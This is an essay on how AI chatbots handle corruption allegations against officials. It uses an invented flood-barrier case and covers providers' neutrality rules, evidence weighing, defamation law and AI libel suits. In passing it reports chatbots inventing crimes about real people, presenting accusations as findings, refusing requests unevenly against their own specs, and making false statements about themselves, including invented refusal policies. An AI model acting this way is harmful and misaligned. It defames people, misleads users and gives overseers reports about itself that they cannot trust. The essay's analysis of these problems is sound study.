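*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions by default, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Claude is also asked to be factually accurate on sensitive topics and to give several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. In a November 2025 post on even-handedness, Anthropic added that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and endorse.

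In the flood barrier case, Claude would need to mention the invoices to be accurate, and the preference for neutral terms would rule out both "the forged papers" and "the disgraced minister". It is less clear what "several perspectives" would require. There is no consensus on whether the minister stole the money, but that is partly because nobody could investigate freely. The constitution relies more on general principles than on detailed rules, so Claude would have to work out for itself how to treat that kind of disagreement.

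Google, xAI and Meta have published shorter statements on balance, which they revise often. The versions described here date from 2025. Google's guidance was that its Gemini app should present multiple points of view on political topics in a balanced way unless the user wanted a specific one. xAI published instructions telling Grok to find sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. When Meta released Llama 4, it wrote that it wanted the model to be able to express both sides of a contentious issue.

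| Provider | What its text would require for the flood barrier | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The invoices, the denial and the closed file, with attention partly in proportion to evidence | What to do when public acceptance and evidence conflict |
| Anthropic | Accurate facts in neutral terms, and several perspectives on the theft | How to treat disagreement that persists because nobody can investigate |
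| Google | The minister's view and the critics' view | How much room each should get |
| xAI | Sources from all parties, with suspicion of media opinion | Whether a ministry's statements deserve the same suspicion |
| Meta | Both sides | What to do when one side has documents and the other has only a denial |

The gap in xAI's instruction could favour the minister. A model that followed the wording literally might give less weight to a newsroom's account than to a ministry's, because only the newsroom is part of the media, even though the ministry has more at stake.

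A provider's published rules are also weak evidence of how its chatbot behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models may fall short of their documents. The 2025 Model Spec said models should generally agree to present perspectives from any point of the opinion spectrum, yet GPT-5.2 declined many of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks. Claude Sonnet 4 refused unevenly in the same experiment, but it came out before Anthropic's constitution, so its refusals are not evidence against that document. Publishing the rules is still useful because, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* points out, it lets outsiders tell which behaviours the company intended.

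### False balance

The best-known example of false balance is climate change coverage. For years, many newspapers quoted a climate scientist and a sceptic side by side, which suggested that experts were evenly divided when most of them agreed. False balance is harder to spot in accusations against ministers because few of them have a body of experts to consult. It helps to weigh each claim separately. In the flood-barrier case, the invoices are fair evidence that the payments took place, weak evidence that the minister stole anything and no evidence about why the barrier failed. Calling the whole affair "disputed" understates the evidence for the payments and overstates the evidence about the barrier's failure.

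The word "disputed" may be inaccurate. The minister denies wrongdoing, but the payments could still be real and lawful. If the ministry has never denied that the payments took place, a summary that presents the minister's denial as contradicting the invoices reports a disagreement that doesn't exist.

A bare denial is also almost no evidence of innocence, because guilty ministers issue denials too. If 98% of guilty ministers and 99% of innocent ones would deny a theft, hearing the denial should barely change anyone's opinion. The summary should still include it, out of fairness to the accused and because the user should know the minister's answer. But if the ministry published delivery records showing what the shell company had supplied, outsiders could check them, and the records would deserve about as much room as the invoices. Weighing claims by evidence can therefore help a government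 that answers in detail.

### Treating a bad record as proof

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the minister must have stolen this money because the government is corrupt. A chatbot may imply this without stating it, for example by opening the summary with the country's corruption ranking.

A government's record is relevant to the probability of theft. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that invoices like these are ten times as likely to appear when a minister has stolen money as when the minister is innocent. In a country where 5% of comparable contracts involve a theft by the minister, the invoices raise the probability to about 34%. Where the share is 20%, they raise it to about 71%.

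But nobody knows the share in the invented country. A corruption ranking is a poor substitute because it describes a whole state, so it would count equally against its most honest minister. Much of a government's reputation may also come from earlier accusations that nobody tested. Many courts restrict evidence of a defendant's past misconduct partly because jurors tend to give it too much weight, and a chatbot's users may do the same.

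A chatbot can also mistakenly count the government's record twice. It does this if it gives the closed file little weight because of that record, then cites the record again as a further reason to believe the accusation.

If a court had found that the same shell company received stolen money under an earlier contract, however, the summary should include that finding. The test is whether a fact would distinguish this contract from an honest one in the same country. A fact about the firm or the payments might do so, but the government's general reputation would not.

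### When officials can speak and critics cannot

A government minister can hold a press conference at any time, while a critic may be in prison or abroad and may have no access to the ministry's files. If a chatbot compares only what each side has said, the minister's account will usually look more complete.

The chatbot should therefore consider what evidence each side could have produced. Only someone with access to the bank records could show where the 60 million dollars ended up, and a critic abroad probably doesn't have it. The ministry should at least be able to show what work it paid for. Its failure to do so counts against it, but only slightly, because secretive governments withhold harmless records too. Likewise, if the newsroom has all the invoices but has published only a few pages, the chatbot should mention that.

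A source who refuses to be named in a permissive jurisdiction may simply want to avoid responsibility, but in the invented country, where critics risk arrest, even a truthful source would probably insist on anonymity. The chatbot still can't check an anonymous claim, so it should give documents more weight than unnamed witnesses. If the charged editor withdrew a story while in custody, the summary should report both facts, because a threatened person might retract a true story.

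None of this makes a critic right. The charge against the editor belongs in the summary because it helps explain why local reporters have not checked the invoices, but a sympathetic portrait of the editor would add nothing about the money.

### The critics' own interests

The minister's critics also have interests at stake. An exile newsroom may depend on donors who expect scandals, and its staff may have personal reasons to hate the government. An opposition party wants the minister's job. A rival state may want to embarrass the whole country. If the chatbot mentioned only the minister's interest in denying the theft, it would be applying a double standard.

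Excluding everyone with an interest would leave almost no sources, because people who know about a ministry's contracts usually worked with it or fought it. A newsroom with a grudge is also more likely to publish documents selectively than to forge them. An outlet that dislikes the minister could publish ten genuine invoices and leave out the receipt that explains them. The chatbot should look for signs of omission, such as gaps in the dates or references to missing attachments.

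Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. If an exile newsroom reports that one of its invoices was forged, or a state auditor reports that money is missing, the chatbot should normally put that near the top of its summary.

When summarizing an opposition party's statement, it helps to separate what the party knows from what it wants. "The opposition says the minister stole the money and must resign" combines an accusation with a demand. If the party is only repeating the newsroom's report, the summary can leave out the party's accusation unless the user asks how politicians have reacted.

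### The case for listing positions

Some people would rather a chatbot only list what each party says, mainly because of its scale. A newspaper that misjudges the invoices competes with other newspapers, but a popular chatbot could repeat the same mistake to millions of people in private conversations. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The models' instructions didn't tell them to persuade anyone, but did invite them to share subjective thoughts.

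Another reason to give a list is that models describe some governments more favourably in one language than in another, and this slant could affect any judgment they make about where the evidence points. A list seems to reduce this risk. It also leaves the conclusion to the user, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy".

These are good reasons for caution, but a list also requires judgment. Someone has to decide which positions to include and in what order, which can introduce slant that the user may not notice. A list also favors whoever issues the most statements. The ministry, the anti-corruption office and the ruling party could each get an entry for the same denial, while the newsroom gets only one. And leaving the conclusion to users helps them only if they have the evidence, which people in the invented country can hardly gather themselves.

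Stray also argues against judging a chatbot only by whether it changes minds. A model trained never to affect anyone's opinion would have an incentive to hide good arguments or even lie. On this view, a change of opinion is acceptable if good evidence caused it, but not if the chatbot caused it by leaving out key information.

### The case for saying where the evidence points

A user who asks about an accusation wants to know how well the evidence supports it. When a chatbot has found documents supporting the accusation and only a bare denial from the government, a list of positions hides that difference. An accountant whose client asked about invoices would explain what they show and what is missing, rather than just report that opinions vary. In a restrictive jurisdiction, a list may also help the government, because an official who can't disprove an accusation may be satisfied if the public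 concludes that nobody can know the truth.

"The evidence points to theft" sounds like a verdict, and many users would remember it as one. The chatbot could also be wrong, since forged invoices can look convincing and a model can't inspect the originals or question the people who signed them.

Both problems become smaller if the chatbot says what each piece of evidence does and doesn't show, and gives no overall verdict. For example, it could write, "The invoices, if genuine, show payments to a shell company, but not who ultimately received the money." The user can check that sentence against the documents, which isn't true of "the minister is probably guilty". This approach doesn't remove the model's slant, but it makes errors easier to find.

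The chatbot should therefore weigh the evidence on the flood-barrier question claim by claim. Listing each side's claims is better when the user asks about values, or when the chatbot can find each side's statements but none of the documents behind them.

### A complete summary of the flood-barrier case

The following answer assumes that nothing in the conversation suggests the user is at risk. A real answer would also include a link beside each claim.

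> No independent body has established whether the minister stole the flood-barrier money. A newsroom abroad has published leaked invoices that, if genuine, show 60 million dollars going to a shell company. No other outlet has verified them, and they do not show who ultimately received the money. The minister denies wrongdoing. The ministry awarded the 240 million dollar contract to a firm that the minister's brother-in-law owns, but that does not prove theft. The anti-corruption office closed its file after three weeks without giving reasons, so outsiders cannot tell what it examined. Prosecutors have charged a local editor with insulting the state, and such cases make it risky for reporters there to check the invoices. The barrier failed and 41 people died, but the sources found do not establish why. Bank records showing who controlled the shell company could help settle the theft question.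 This summary uses sources available on 5 December 2026.

| Part of the summary | Reason for the choice |
| --- | --- |
| "No independent body has established" | It answers the question first. "There is no proof" would sound like a clearance. |
| The invoices | They come next because they are the main evidence. "If genuine" covers the possibility of forgery. |
| "No other outlet has verified them" | Nine articles repeat the newsroom's report, and the user might mistake them for nine confirmations. |
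| "who ultimately received the money" | It marks where the evidence stops, which matters most to an innocent minister. |
| The denial | It stands directly after the accusation, in a neutral verb. It is short because the minister has offered no details in this case. |
| The brother-in-law | The family tie is relevant to how the firm got the contract. His name would add nothing. |
| The closed file | The summary gives the missing reasons as a fact and does not guess at a motive. |
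| The editor | The charge helps explain the lack of local reporting. The sentence does not suggest that the editor is right about the minister. |
| The deaths | They are in a separate paragraph from the invoices, so that the summary does not imply that missing money killed 41 people. |
| The bank records | The user learns what evidence could change the picture, in either direction. |
| The date | Someone may read a saved copy after a court has ruled. |

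Although the summary spends only four words on the minister's denial and many more on the invoices, which might look unfair, it also includes points in the minister's favor: the phrase "if genuine", the lack of verification, the unknown recipient, and the fact that a family tie does not prove theft. A supporter of the minister could still object to the sentence about the editor, but the chatbot should keep it because it explains the local press's silence.

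The summary leaves out the country's corruption ranking, the opposition's demands and the rival government's broadcasts because none of them helps show what happened to the money. If the ministry published delivery records for the shell company's work, the summary should describe them directly after the invoices, and its first paragraph would need rewriting.

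## Defamation law and the reporting of allegations

The minister in the flood-barrier case might sue the provider over the summary above. Defamation law lets people seek damages, or a court order against repeating the statement, when somebody publishes a false statement that harms their reputation. The rules differ widely between countries. Most of them assume that a person decided what to publish, but a chatbot writes its answers without anyone at the provider reading them.

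### What a claimant has to prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling about Google's chatbots, Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant, reach a third party, be understood by that person as defamatory, and cause injury. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation can be defamation, because the user is a third party, but not if the only person who has seen it is the minister suing over it. In England the claimant must also show that the statement has caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to, which is difficult if very few people have read it.

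English and American defamation law differ most over who has to prove whether a statement is true. An English court presumes that a defamatory statement is false, and the publisher has to prove that it is substantially true. In the United States, the claimant generally has to prove that a statement about a public matter is false. Suppose a chatbot has called the minister a thief and nobody can obtain the shell company's bank records. On the question of truth, the provider would lose in England because it couldn't prove the theft, and the minister would lose in the United States because he or she couldn't disprove it.

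American law also protects honest mistakes about powerful people. Since *New York Times v Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite isn't required. The same standard applies to public figures, and a foreign minister would almost certainly count as one. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness. Some American lawyers and politicians want to abolish the actual malice standard, but the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had hoped to use for that purpose, according to a July 2026 Techdirt post.

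Under the repetition rule, which English courts apply strictly, a publisher who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first made it, even if they attribute it to that person. To establish truth, someone who writes "a newsroom says the minister stole the money" has to prove the theft, not just that the newsroom said so. American law has a similar rule, though a claimant must still meet the requirements on falsity and fault.

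The repetition rule leaves room to report allegations because English courts first decide what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean, and mentioning an allegation does not always imply guilt. *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) concerned newspaper reports that the police fraud squad was looking into a company. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an ordinary reader would not take a report of an inquiry to mean guilt. English judges now distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them and that there are grounds to investigate. A publisher has less to prove if the words mean only that there are grounds to investigate. But to prove reasonable grounds for suspicion, it usually has to point to something the claimant did, and other people's accusations are not enough.

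### Ministers, ministries and prosecutors

In some countries, a minister can sue for defamation but a ministry cannot. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993), the House of Lords ruled that government bodies can't sue for libel, because the fear of being sued would discourage criticism of elected authorities. American law had already reached a similar position in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Sullivan, a city commissioner in Alabama, sued over an advertisement that criticized the police without naming him, and the Supreme Court refused to let him treat criticism of a government's work as a libel of himself. Writing "The ministry wasted the flood-barrier money" is therefore fairly safe in both countries, unless readers would take "the ministry" to mean the minister.

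Some other free countries let governments go to court over statements about them. In 2023 the German government won an injunction against the journalist Julian Reichelt, who had posted that Germany was paying development aid to the Taliban. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction in April 2024.

The minister's relatives and their companies can sue too. An American court might treat the brother-in-law as a private figure, who would have to prove only carelessness. In England his firm could sue if it showed serious financial loss. A sentence about the firm may therefore carry more legal risk than one about the minister, and a provider's lawyers could easily overlook that risk.

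Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, by UNESCO's count, so an official can often leave the matter to prosecutors. The official then risks no money, and the accused may go to prison. Some permissive jurisdictions also have these laws. England abolished criminal libel in 2010, but some American states still have it. In 2018 police in New Hampshire charged a man who had written online that their chief was covering up for a corrupt officer, though prosecutors later dropped the case. Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who makes or spreads a damaging factual claim about another person and cannot prove it true. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation.

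A chatbot can't go to prison, so prosecutors would have to charge a person. In the flood-barrier case, that could be an employee at the provider's local office or a user who forwarded the answer, even though neither of them wrote it.

### Defences for a report of an allegation

| Defence | What the provider would have to show | What it might cover in the flood-barrier summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
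| Truth | That the statement is substantially true | The contract, the family tie, the closed file and the deaths |
| Fair report | That it gave a fair and accurate account of official proceedings or statements | The ministry's denial and the charge against the editor |
| Neutral reportage | That it reported a dispute accurately and impartially, without endorsing either side | The invoices together with the denial |
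| Public interest (England) | That it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest | Possibly the whole summary |

The defence of fair report favours the government's account in restrictive jurisdictions. English law protects fair and accurate reports of public court hearings anywhere in the world, and of notices that any government issues to inform the public. If a compliant judge convicted the editor, a provider could safely report the conviction in England, but the defence would not cover a report of leaked invoices. A provider that told its chatbot to use only legally protected material would therefore publish the government's version of events.

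American courts disagree about whether the protection covers reports of foreign governments' statements. In *Lee v Dong-A Ilbo* (1988), Korean-language newspapers had repeated a South Korean government statement that linked a man living in the United States to North Korean espionage. A federal appeals court denied them the protection, partly because Americans can't assume that another government's statements are reliable. The court's reasoning fits the flood-barrier case, because the office that closed the file may answer to the person it was investigating.

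Neutral reportage suits a chatbot better than the other defences because it doesn't require the publisher to have verified the accusation. In *Edwards v National Audubon Society* (1977), an American appeals court protected a newspaper that had accurately reported a conservation group's attack on several scientists. Several states have rejected the defence, however, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it. England's Defamation Act 2013 includes a version of it. If a publisher accurately and impartially reports a dispute involving the claimant, the court must disregard the publisher's failure to verify the accusation when deciding whether the publisher reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. The account has to be impartial, so a provider could lose this protection if its chatbot wrote that the newsroom had "exposed" the minister.

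### The chatbot cases so far

| Dispute | What the AI output stated | Outcome or latest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Hood, Australia | That a whistleblower was guilty in the bribery scandal he had reported | Hood dropped the matter by early 2024 |
| Walters v OpenAI, Georgia | That a radio host was accused of embezzlement | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v Google, Minnesota | That a solar company faced a suit by the state's attorney general | A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
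| Two publishers v Google, Munich | That the publishers had links to subscription scams | The court issued a preliminary injunction in May 2026, and Google said it would appeal |
| Starbuck v Google, Delaware | That an activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v Google, Illinois | That an author was serving a life sentence for murder | The judge let most of the case proceed in September 2026 |

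Hood's complaint is mainly of historical interest, because no court ruled on it. He had helped expose bribes to foreign officials while working for a company owned by Australia's central bank. By 2023 he was a mayor in Victoria, and ChatGPT was describing him as one of the people guilty of the bribery.

In the Walters case, a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. As Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age*, it answered that Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation, although Walters had no part in the suit. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because it concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had received invented answers from ChatGPT before and had seen several warnings, and ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't do what he asked. Walters also had no evidence that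 anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect a false answer.

Wolf River's case may be stronger because the company appears to be a private figure and can point to lost business. According to Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit on Google. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The January ruling settled only which court should hear the case. Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

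Robby Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including accusations by a former wife who doesn't exist. Judge Adams let the case proceed, but under a very low standard. In Delaware a complaint can proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable, and Google had accepted for this motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely on the AI tool's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google's records may not support that figure, because chatbots are unreliable sources of information about themselves. The Oversight Board's models, for example, invented refusal policies.

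James Keene worked undercover for the FBI to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, stated that Keene himself was serving a life sentence for three murders, citing a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Keene's suit go ahead over the life-sentence statement, but not over a statement that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997.

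The Munich court went further than any of the American ones. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, and Google's AI Overview began with "Yes". The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's system had put it in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It added that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had published the false claims. The injunction carries fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation.

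These rulings came early in the cases, except in Walters, which the court decided on the evidence without a trial. They still suggest that providers can't rely on the rules that protect websites from liability for other people's posts. In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Can AI Libel You* (2026), legal scholars argue that Section 230, the American law that provides this protection, doesn't cover AI-generated text. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit did not rely on Section 230.

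### Accurate reports of real allegations

In all six disputes, the complaint was that the AI had invented a fact or attached it to the wrong person. A good summary of the flood-barrier affair instead reports an accusation that someone actually made, and courts have barely considered whether a provider is liable for reporting one.

The closest cases are two suits by Sergii Grybniak, a crypto entrepreneur, against Google and xAI. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the SEC, the US financial regulator, had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud question for trial, and he then settled without admitting or denying the accusations. According to the lawsuits, Grok's output stated that a court had ruled that he committed securities fraud, and Gemini's stated that he had been held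 legally responsible for deceptive conduct. If so, both models presented an accusation as a finding. An accurate summary would have been "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and he settled without admitting or denying it."

Part of the Munich court's reasoning would apply even to an accurate summary. A chatbot that reports the invoices correctly still uses its own words and structure, so a German court might treat the summary as the provider's own statement. The provider would then have to prove any damaging factual claim, and the Munich court did not accept customer reviews on rating sites as proof. But the court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in no source. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court also dismissed a suit over an AI Overview because the summary was not false.

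German law also lets journalists report suspicions that they cannot prove. They need a minimum of supporting evidence, a matter of public interest and balanced wording, and they normally have to ask the accused for comment. A chatbot can meet most of these conditions but can't ask the accused for comment. A denial that the accused has already published might be an adequate substitute, though a court could decide otherwise if the denial addresses a different accusation.

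### A speaker with no editor

Several defences depend on what the publisher believed, and it is unclear whose belief counts when a chatbot wrote the text. Adams explains that a claimant who sues an organization in the United States must show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Before anyone complains, there may be no such person, because nobody at the provider has read the answer. The actual malice standard therefore gives a provider strong, perhaps excessive, protection until it receives a complaint.

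The English public interest defence may be harder for a chatbot provider to use, because it requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest, and the provider had no belief about an answer it never saw. The provider could argue that it reasonably believed in the rules it gave the chatbot, such as naming a source for every accusation and including the denial. Written rules and test results would support that argument, but no English court has ruled on it. On a similar point about opinions, the Munich court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's conviction.

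The defenses of truth and fair report suit a chatbot better because they depend mainly on whether the text matches the facts or the official record. A provider can check this automatically, at least in part, by comparing each sentence with the page it cites. The Munich court pointed out that Google could have done so without contacting anyone.

General disclaimers have had mixed results. OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia. In the Keene and Starbuck cases, the judges declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what users had seen. The Keene ruling also distinguished someone who asks a chatbot to write something from someone who makes an ordinary Google search and expects facts. In Munich, Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong failed. The court said the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer.

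Links to sources did not help Google's defense either. The Keene judge reasoned that a citation makes a statement look verified, so readers have less reason to check it.

A specific qualification is more useful than a general disclaimer because it changes what the sentence means. Adding "AI can make mistakes" to "the minister stole the money" still leaves an accusation of theft, while adding "no other outlet has verified the invoices" shows how weak the accusation is. English courts read a publication as a whole, so a clear qualification can cancel a damaging impression. But German courts allow for readers who see only the beginning, which is a good reason to put the qualification in the opening lines.

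### Two wordings compared

A blunt answer to the flood-barrier question is "The minister stole 60 million dollars of flood-barrier money." A careful answer, shortened from the full summary, is "A newsroom abroad has published leaked invoices that, if genuine, show 60 million dollars going to a shell company. They do not show who ultimately received the money. The minister denies wrongdoing."

| Rules | Blunt version | Careful version |
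| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The minister must prove that it is false and that someone responsible knew this or recklessly ignored it. That is difficult before a complaint and easier afterwards. | The minister would have to show that true sentences add up to a false accusation, and would also have to prove actual malice. The claim would probably fail. |
| England | The provider must prove the theft and can't. A public interest defence would be weak because the source never said it. | A court might read it as saying only that there are grounds to investigate. The provider could also try the public interest defence. |
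| Criminal defamation, where the accused must prove truth | It is probably an offence. | It may still be an offence if the law also punishes people for spreading an accusation. |

The blunt version is a garbled claim much like those Grybniak complains about. An accused politician's lawyers can use the difference between the two wordings. After the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2015 on money in Najib Razak's accounts, his lawyers wrote to ask whether the newspaper was accusing him of misappropriating nearly 700 million dollars. If it had answered yes, it would have had to defend a much larger claim than the one it had investigated.

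Putting the payments next to the 41 deaths could also give the minister grounds to argue that the summary blamed the deaths on a theft. The Munich court refused to ban a claim that readers could at most infer from the overview, because it bans implied claims only if the text makes the inference unavoidable. English judges look for the meaning an ordinary reader would take from the text, so a provider shouldn't count on the same leniency in England.

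### Where a claimant can sue

A chatbot's answer can reach readers in many countries, and courts in a country where people read a statement often accept cases about the harm it caused there. In 2002 Australia's highest court let the businessman Joseph Gutnick sue the American publisher Dow Jones in Victoria over an article stored on a server in New Jersey. England has since restricted such cases, and its courts won't hear a defamation claim against a publisher based outside the United Kingdom unless England is clearly the most appropriate place for it.

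The flood-barrier minister would probably prefer to sue at home. An American provider could ignore the judgment in the United States, where a 2010 law stops courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American speech protections. But the minister could still collect from the provider's local bank account or pressure its local staff. Court orders are easier to enforce across borders within the European Union, and according to PPC Land the Munich injunction isn't limited to Germany.

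Claimants also choose between courts within one country. Starbuck lives in Tennessee but sued in Delaware, where Google is registered and where complaints easily get past the first stage. Claims Journal calls Delaware a preferred venue for politically charged defamation suits and notes that French president Emmanuel Macron is suing the podcaster Candace Owens there.

A defamation suit over a chatbot's answer could endanger the chatbot's users. The claimant has to prove that someone else received the answer, and may ask the court for the provider's records to do so. If a minister accused of theft sued in a permissive jurisdiction and obtained the names of people who had asked about the allegation, prosecutors in the minister's own country could use them as a list of suspects. A judge could instead order the provider to disclose only how many people received the answer, and the provider should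 ask for that.

### Correction after notice

A complaint changes a provider's legal position because the provider can no longer claim ignorance. Starbuck, Keene and Grybniak all allege that false statements continued after they notified the companies. Keene's amended complaint, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), includes an overview from September 2026 that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The phrase exaggerates his real record rather than inventing murders, so a correction may remove the worst error but leave the model prone to overstatement.

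In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search eight days later still produced similar text. Google later argued that an update had removed the false claims, but the court found that the claims could reappear.

Correcting a chatbot is harder than correcting a newspaper article because there is no single text to change. A provider can alter what the chatbot retrieves, retrain the model, check each new answer against its sources or block a name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood" or any of a handful of other names. The block would stop the false story about Hood and bribery, but also a true account of how he exposed the bribery.

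If the flood-barrier minister complains that the summary is defamatory, the provider should compare each sentence with its source. It should correct anything the sources don't support and add the minister's answer if it is missing. Adding the answer can also matter legally, because a publisher that refuses a claimant's request to publish a reasonable reply loses some of the protection English law gives to reports of official statements. But a letter from the minister calling the invoices forged is another denial and doesn't oblige the provider to delete an accurate report. Bank records showing that the payments never took place would justify rewriting the summary.

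### Suits that aim to silence critics

A claimant can benefit from a suit without winning it, because the defendant has to spend time and money on a defence. Lawyers call such cases SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation. When a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, she was facing more than 40 libel cases, many of them from politicians and business people.

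Most American states let defendants seek early dismissal of such suits. A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to offer similar protection in cross-border civil cases. These laws help publishers who want to fight, but an AI company may not want to. A newsroom that spent a year on the flood-barrier invoices has reasons to defend its story, while one answer about a foreign minister is worth almost nothing to the company. Blocking the minister's name would be cheaper than hiring a lawyer, and users wouldn't know why the chatbot had stopped answering.

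An official might get an allegation blocked without suing, just by sending a few threatening letters. Because one model serves users everywhere, the block could also remove the allegation in countries whose courts would have rejected the defamation claim. A provider can make this less likely by requiring evidence of a specific error before it removes anything, and by publishing the demands it receives from officials.

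Not every claimant is a bully, however. Wolf River says it lost customers over a lawsuit that never existed, and Hood was himself a critic of corruption. In the flood-barrier case, the editor might have the best claim. If a chatbot misreported the charge of insulting the state as a conviction for bribery, the editor would need a court willing to order a correction, and might have to look for one abroad.

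## Local bans on criticism and the provider's choices

Defamation law offers some defences for a careful report of an allegation. But laws that shield the authorities from criticism often offer none, so a provider can break them even if every sentence in its summary is true.

### Laws that can reach a true summary

| Kind of law | Example | What it forbids | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulting a ruler | Thailand, Criminal Code, section 112 | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | 3 to 15 years in prison for each offence |
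| Sedition | China, Criminal Law, article 105 | Inciting people to subvert state power, including by spreading "rumours" | Up to 5 years, or at least 5 for ringleaders and serious cases |
| False news and correction orders | Singapore, Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act | Ignoring a minister's order to correct a false statement of fact | For a person, up to 12 months and 20,000 Singapore dollars; for a company, up to 500,000 |
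| Anti-state propaganda | Vietnam, 2015 Penal Code, article 117 | Making, storing or spreading material against the state | 5 to 12 years, and up to 20 in the gravest cases |
| Rules for AI services | China, Interim Measures for generative AI | Generating content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image | Warnings and suspension, plus penalties under other laws; blocking for foreign services |

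Section 112 protects only royalty, so it would not cover the flood-barrier minister, but it can still be applied to arguments about public contracts. In January 2021 the Thai opposition politician Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit criticized the government for relying on a vaccine maker that the king owned. The government filed a complaint under section 112, and prosecutors indicted him the following year. Thai courts don't accept truth as a defence to this charge.

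Vietnam's law can punish people for compiling facts. In 2017 a court sentenced the blogger Nguyễn Ngọc Như Quỳnh to ten years in prison under an earlier version of article 117. The case against her included a document listing 31 people who had died in police custody. A chatbot's summary of such deaths would closely resemble that document.

Most users are more likely to face a small fine than a long prison sentence. *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026) describes a person fined 7.5 million dong (285 dollars) over joke photos of rice turning into popcorn during a heatwave. A law in force since July raises the maximum fine to 50 million dong, plus account suspension, and adds offences such as "causing division among the people".

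Singapore's law is different because a correction order adds text instead of removing it. In November 2019 Facebook showed users in Singapore a notice that the government said a post contained false information, but they could still read the post. If the flood-barrier ministry had this power, it could make a chatbot attach a similar notice to its summary, and the user would still learn about the invoices. But any minister in Singapore can issue such an order, and the publisher has to obey it while appealing. In the flood-barrier case, the accused minister could officially declare the accusation false before any court had reviewed it.

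### Old laws applied to chatbots

Only one row of the table concerns a law written for AI. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) reports that governments often control what AI models can say through existing rules, such as national security and anti-state propaganda laws. This finding comes from two surveys by The Future of Free Speech, from 2025 and 2026, which together cover 12 countries and regions. A provider that watches only for new AI bills will therefore miss much of its legal risk.

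In the 2025 survey, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws protect speech that involves generative AI:

| Jurisdiction | Score | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 93.8% | A patchwork of state laws, for example on political deepfakes |
| European Union | 91.3% | Broad hate speech rules and a vague duty to reduce "systemic risk" |
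| Brazil | 85.8% | Growing intervention against online harms, and a vaguely worded AI bill |
| South Korea | 70.0% | Strict use of defamation law |
| India | 58.5% | Selective enforcement and removal of lawful speech |
| China | 12.0% | Ideological control of what models may produce |

The gap between China and the rest is too large to depend on how the researchers weighted their questions, but the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the European Union could easily depend on it. The scores describe laws and policies, and because India had no dedicated AI law, its score came entirely from older legislation.

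A restriction's effect abroad depends on the stage at which the government intervenes. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, distinguishes interventions in infrastructure, development and deployment in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. An order about deployment, such as one to block an answer, can be applied only within the country. A rule about development may also affect users elsewhere, because the training it governs affects every copy of the model.

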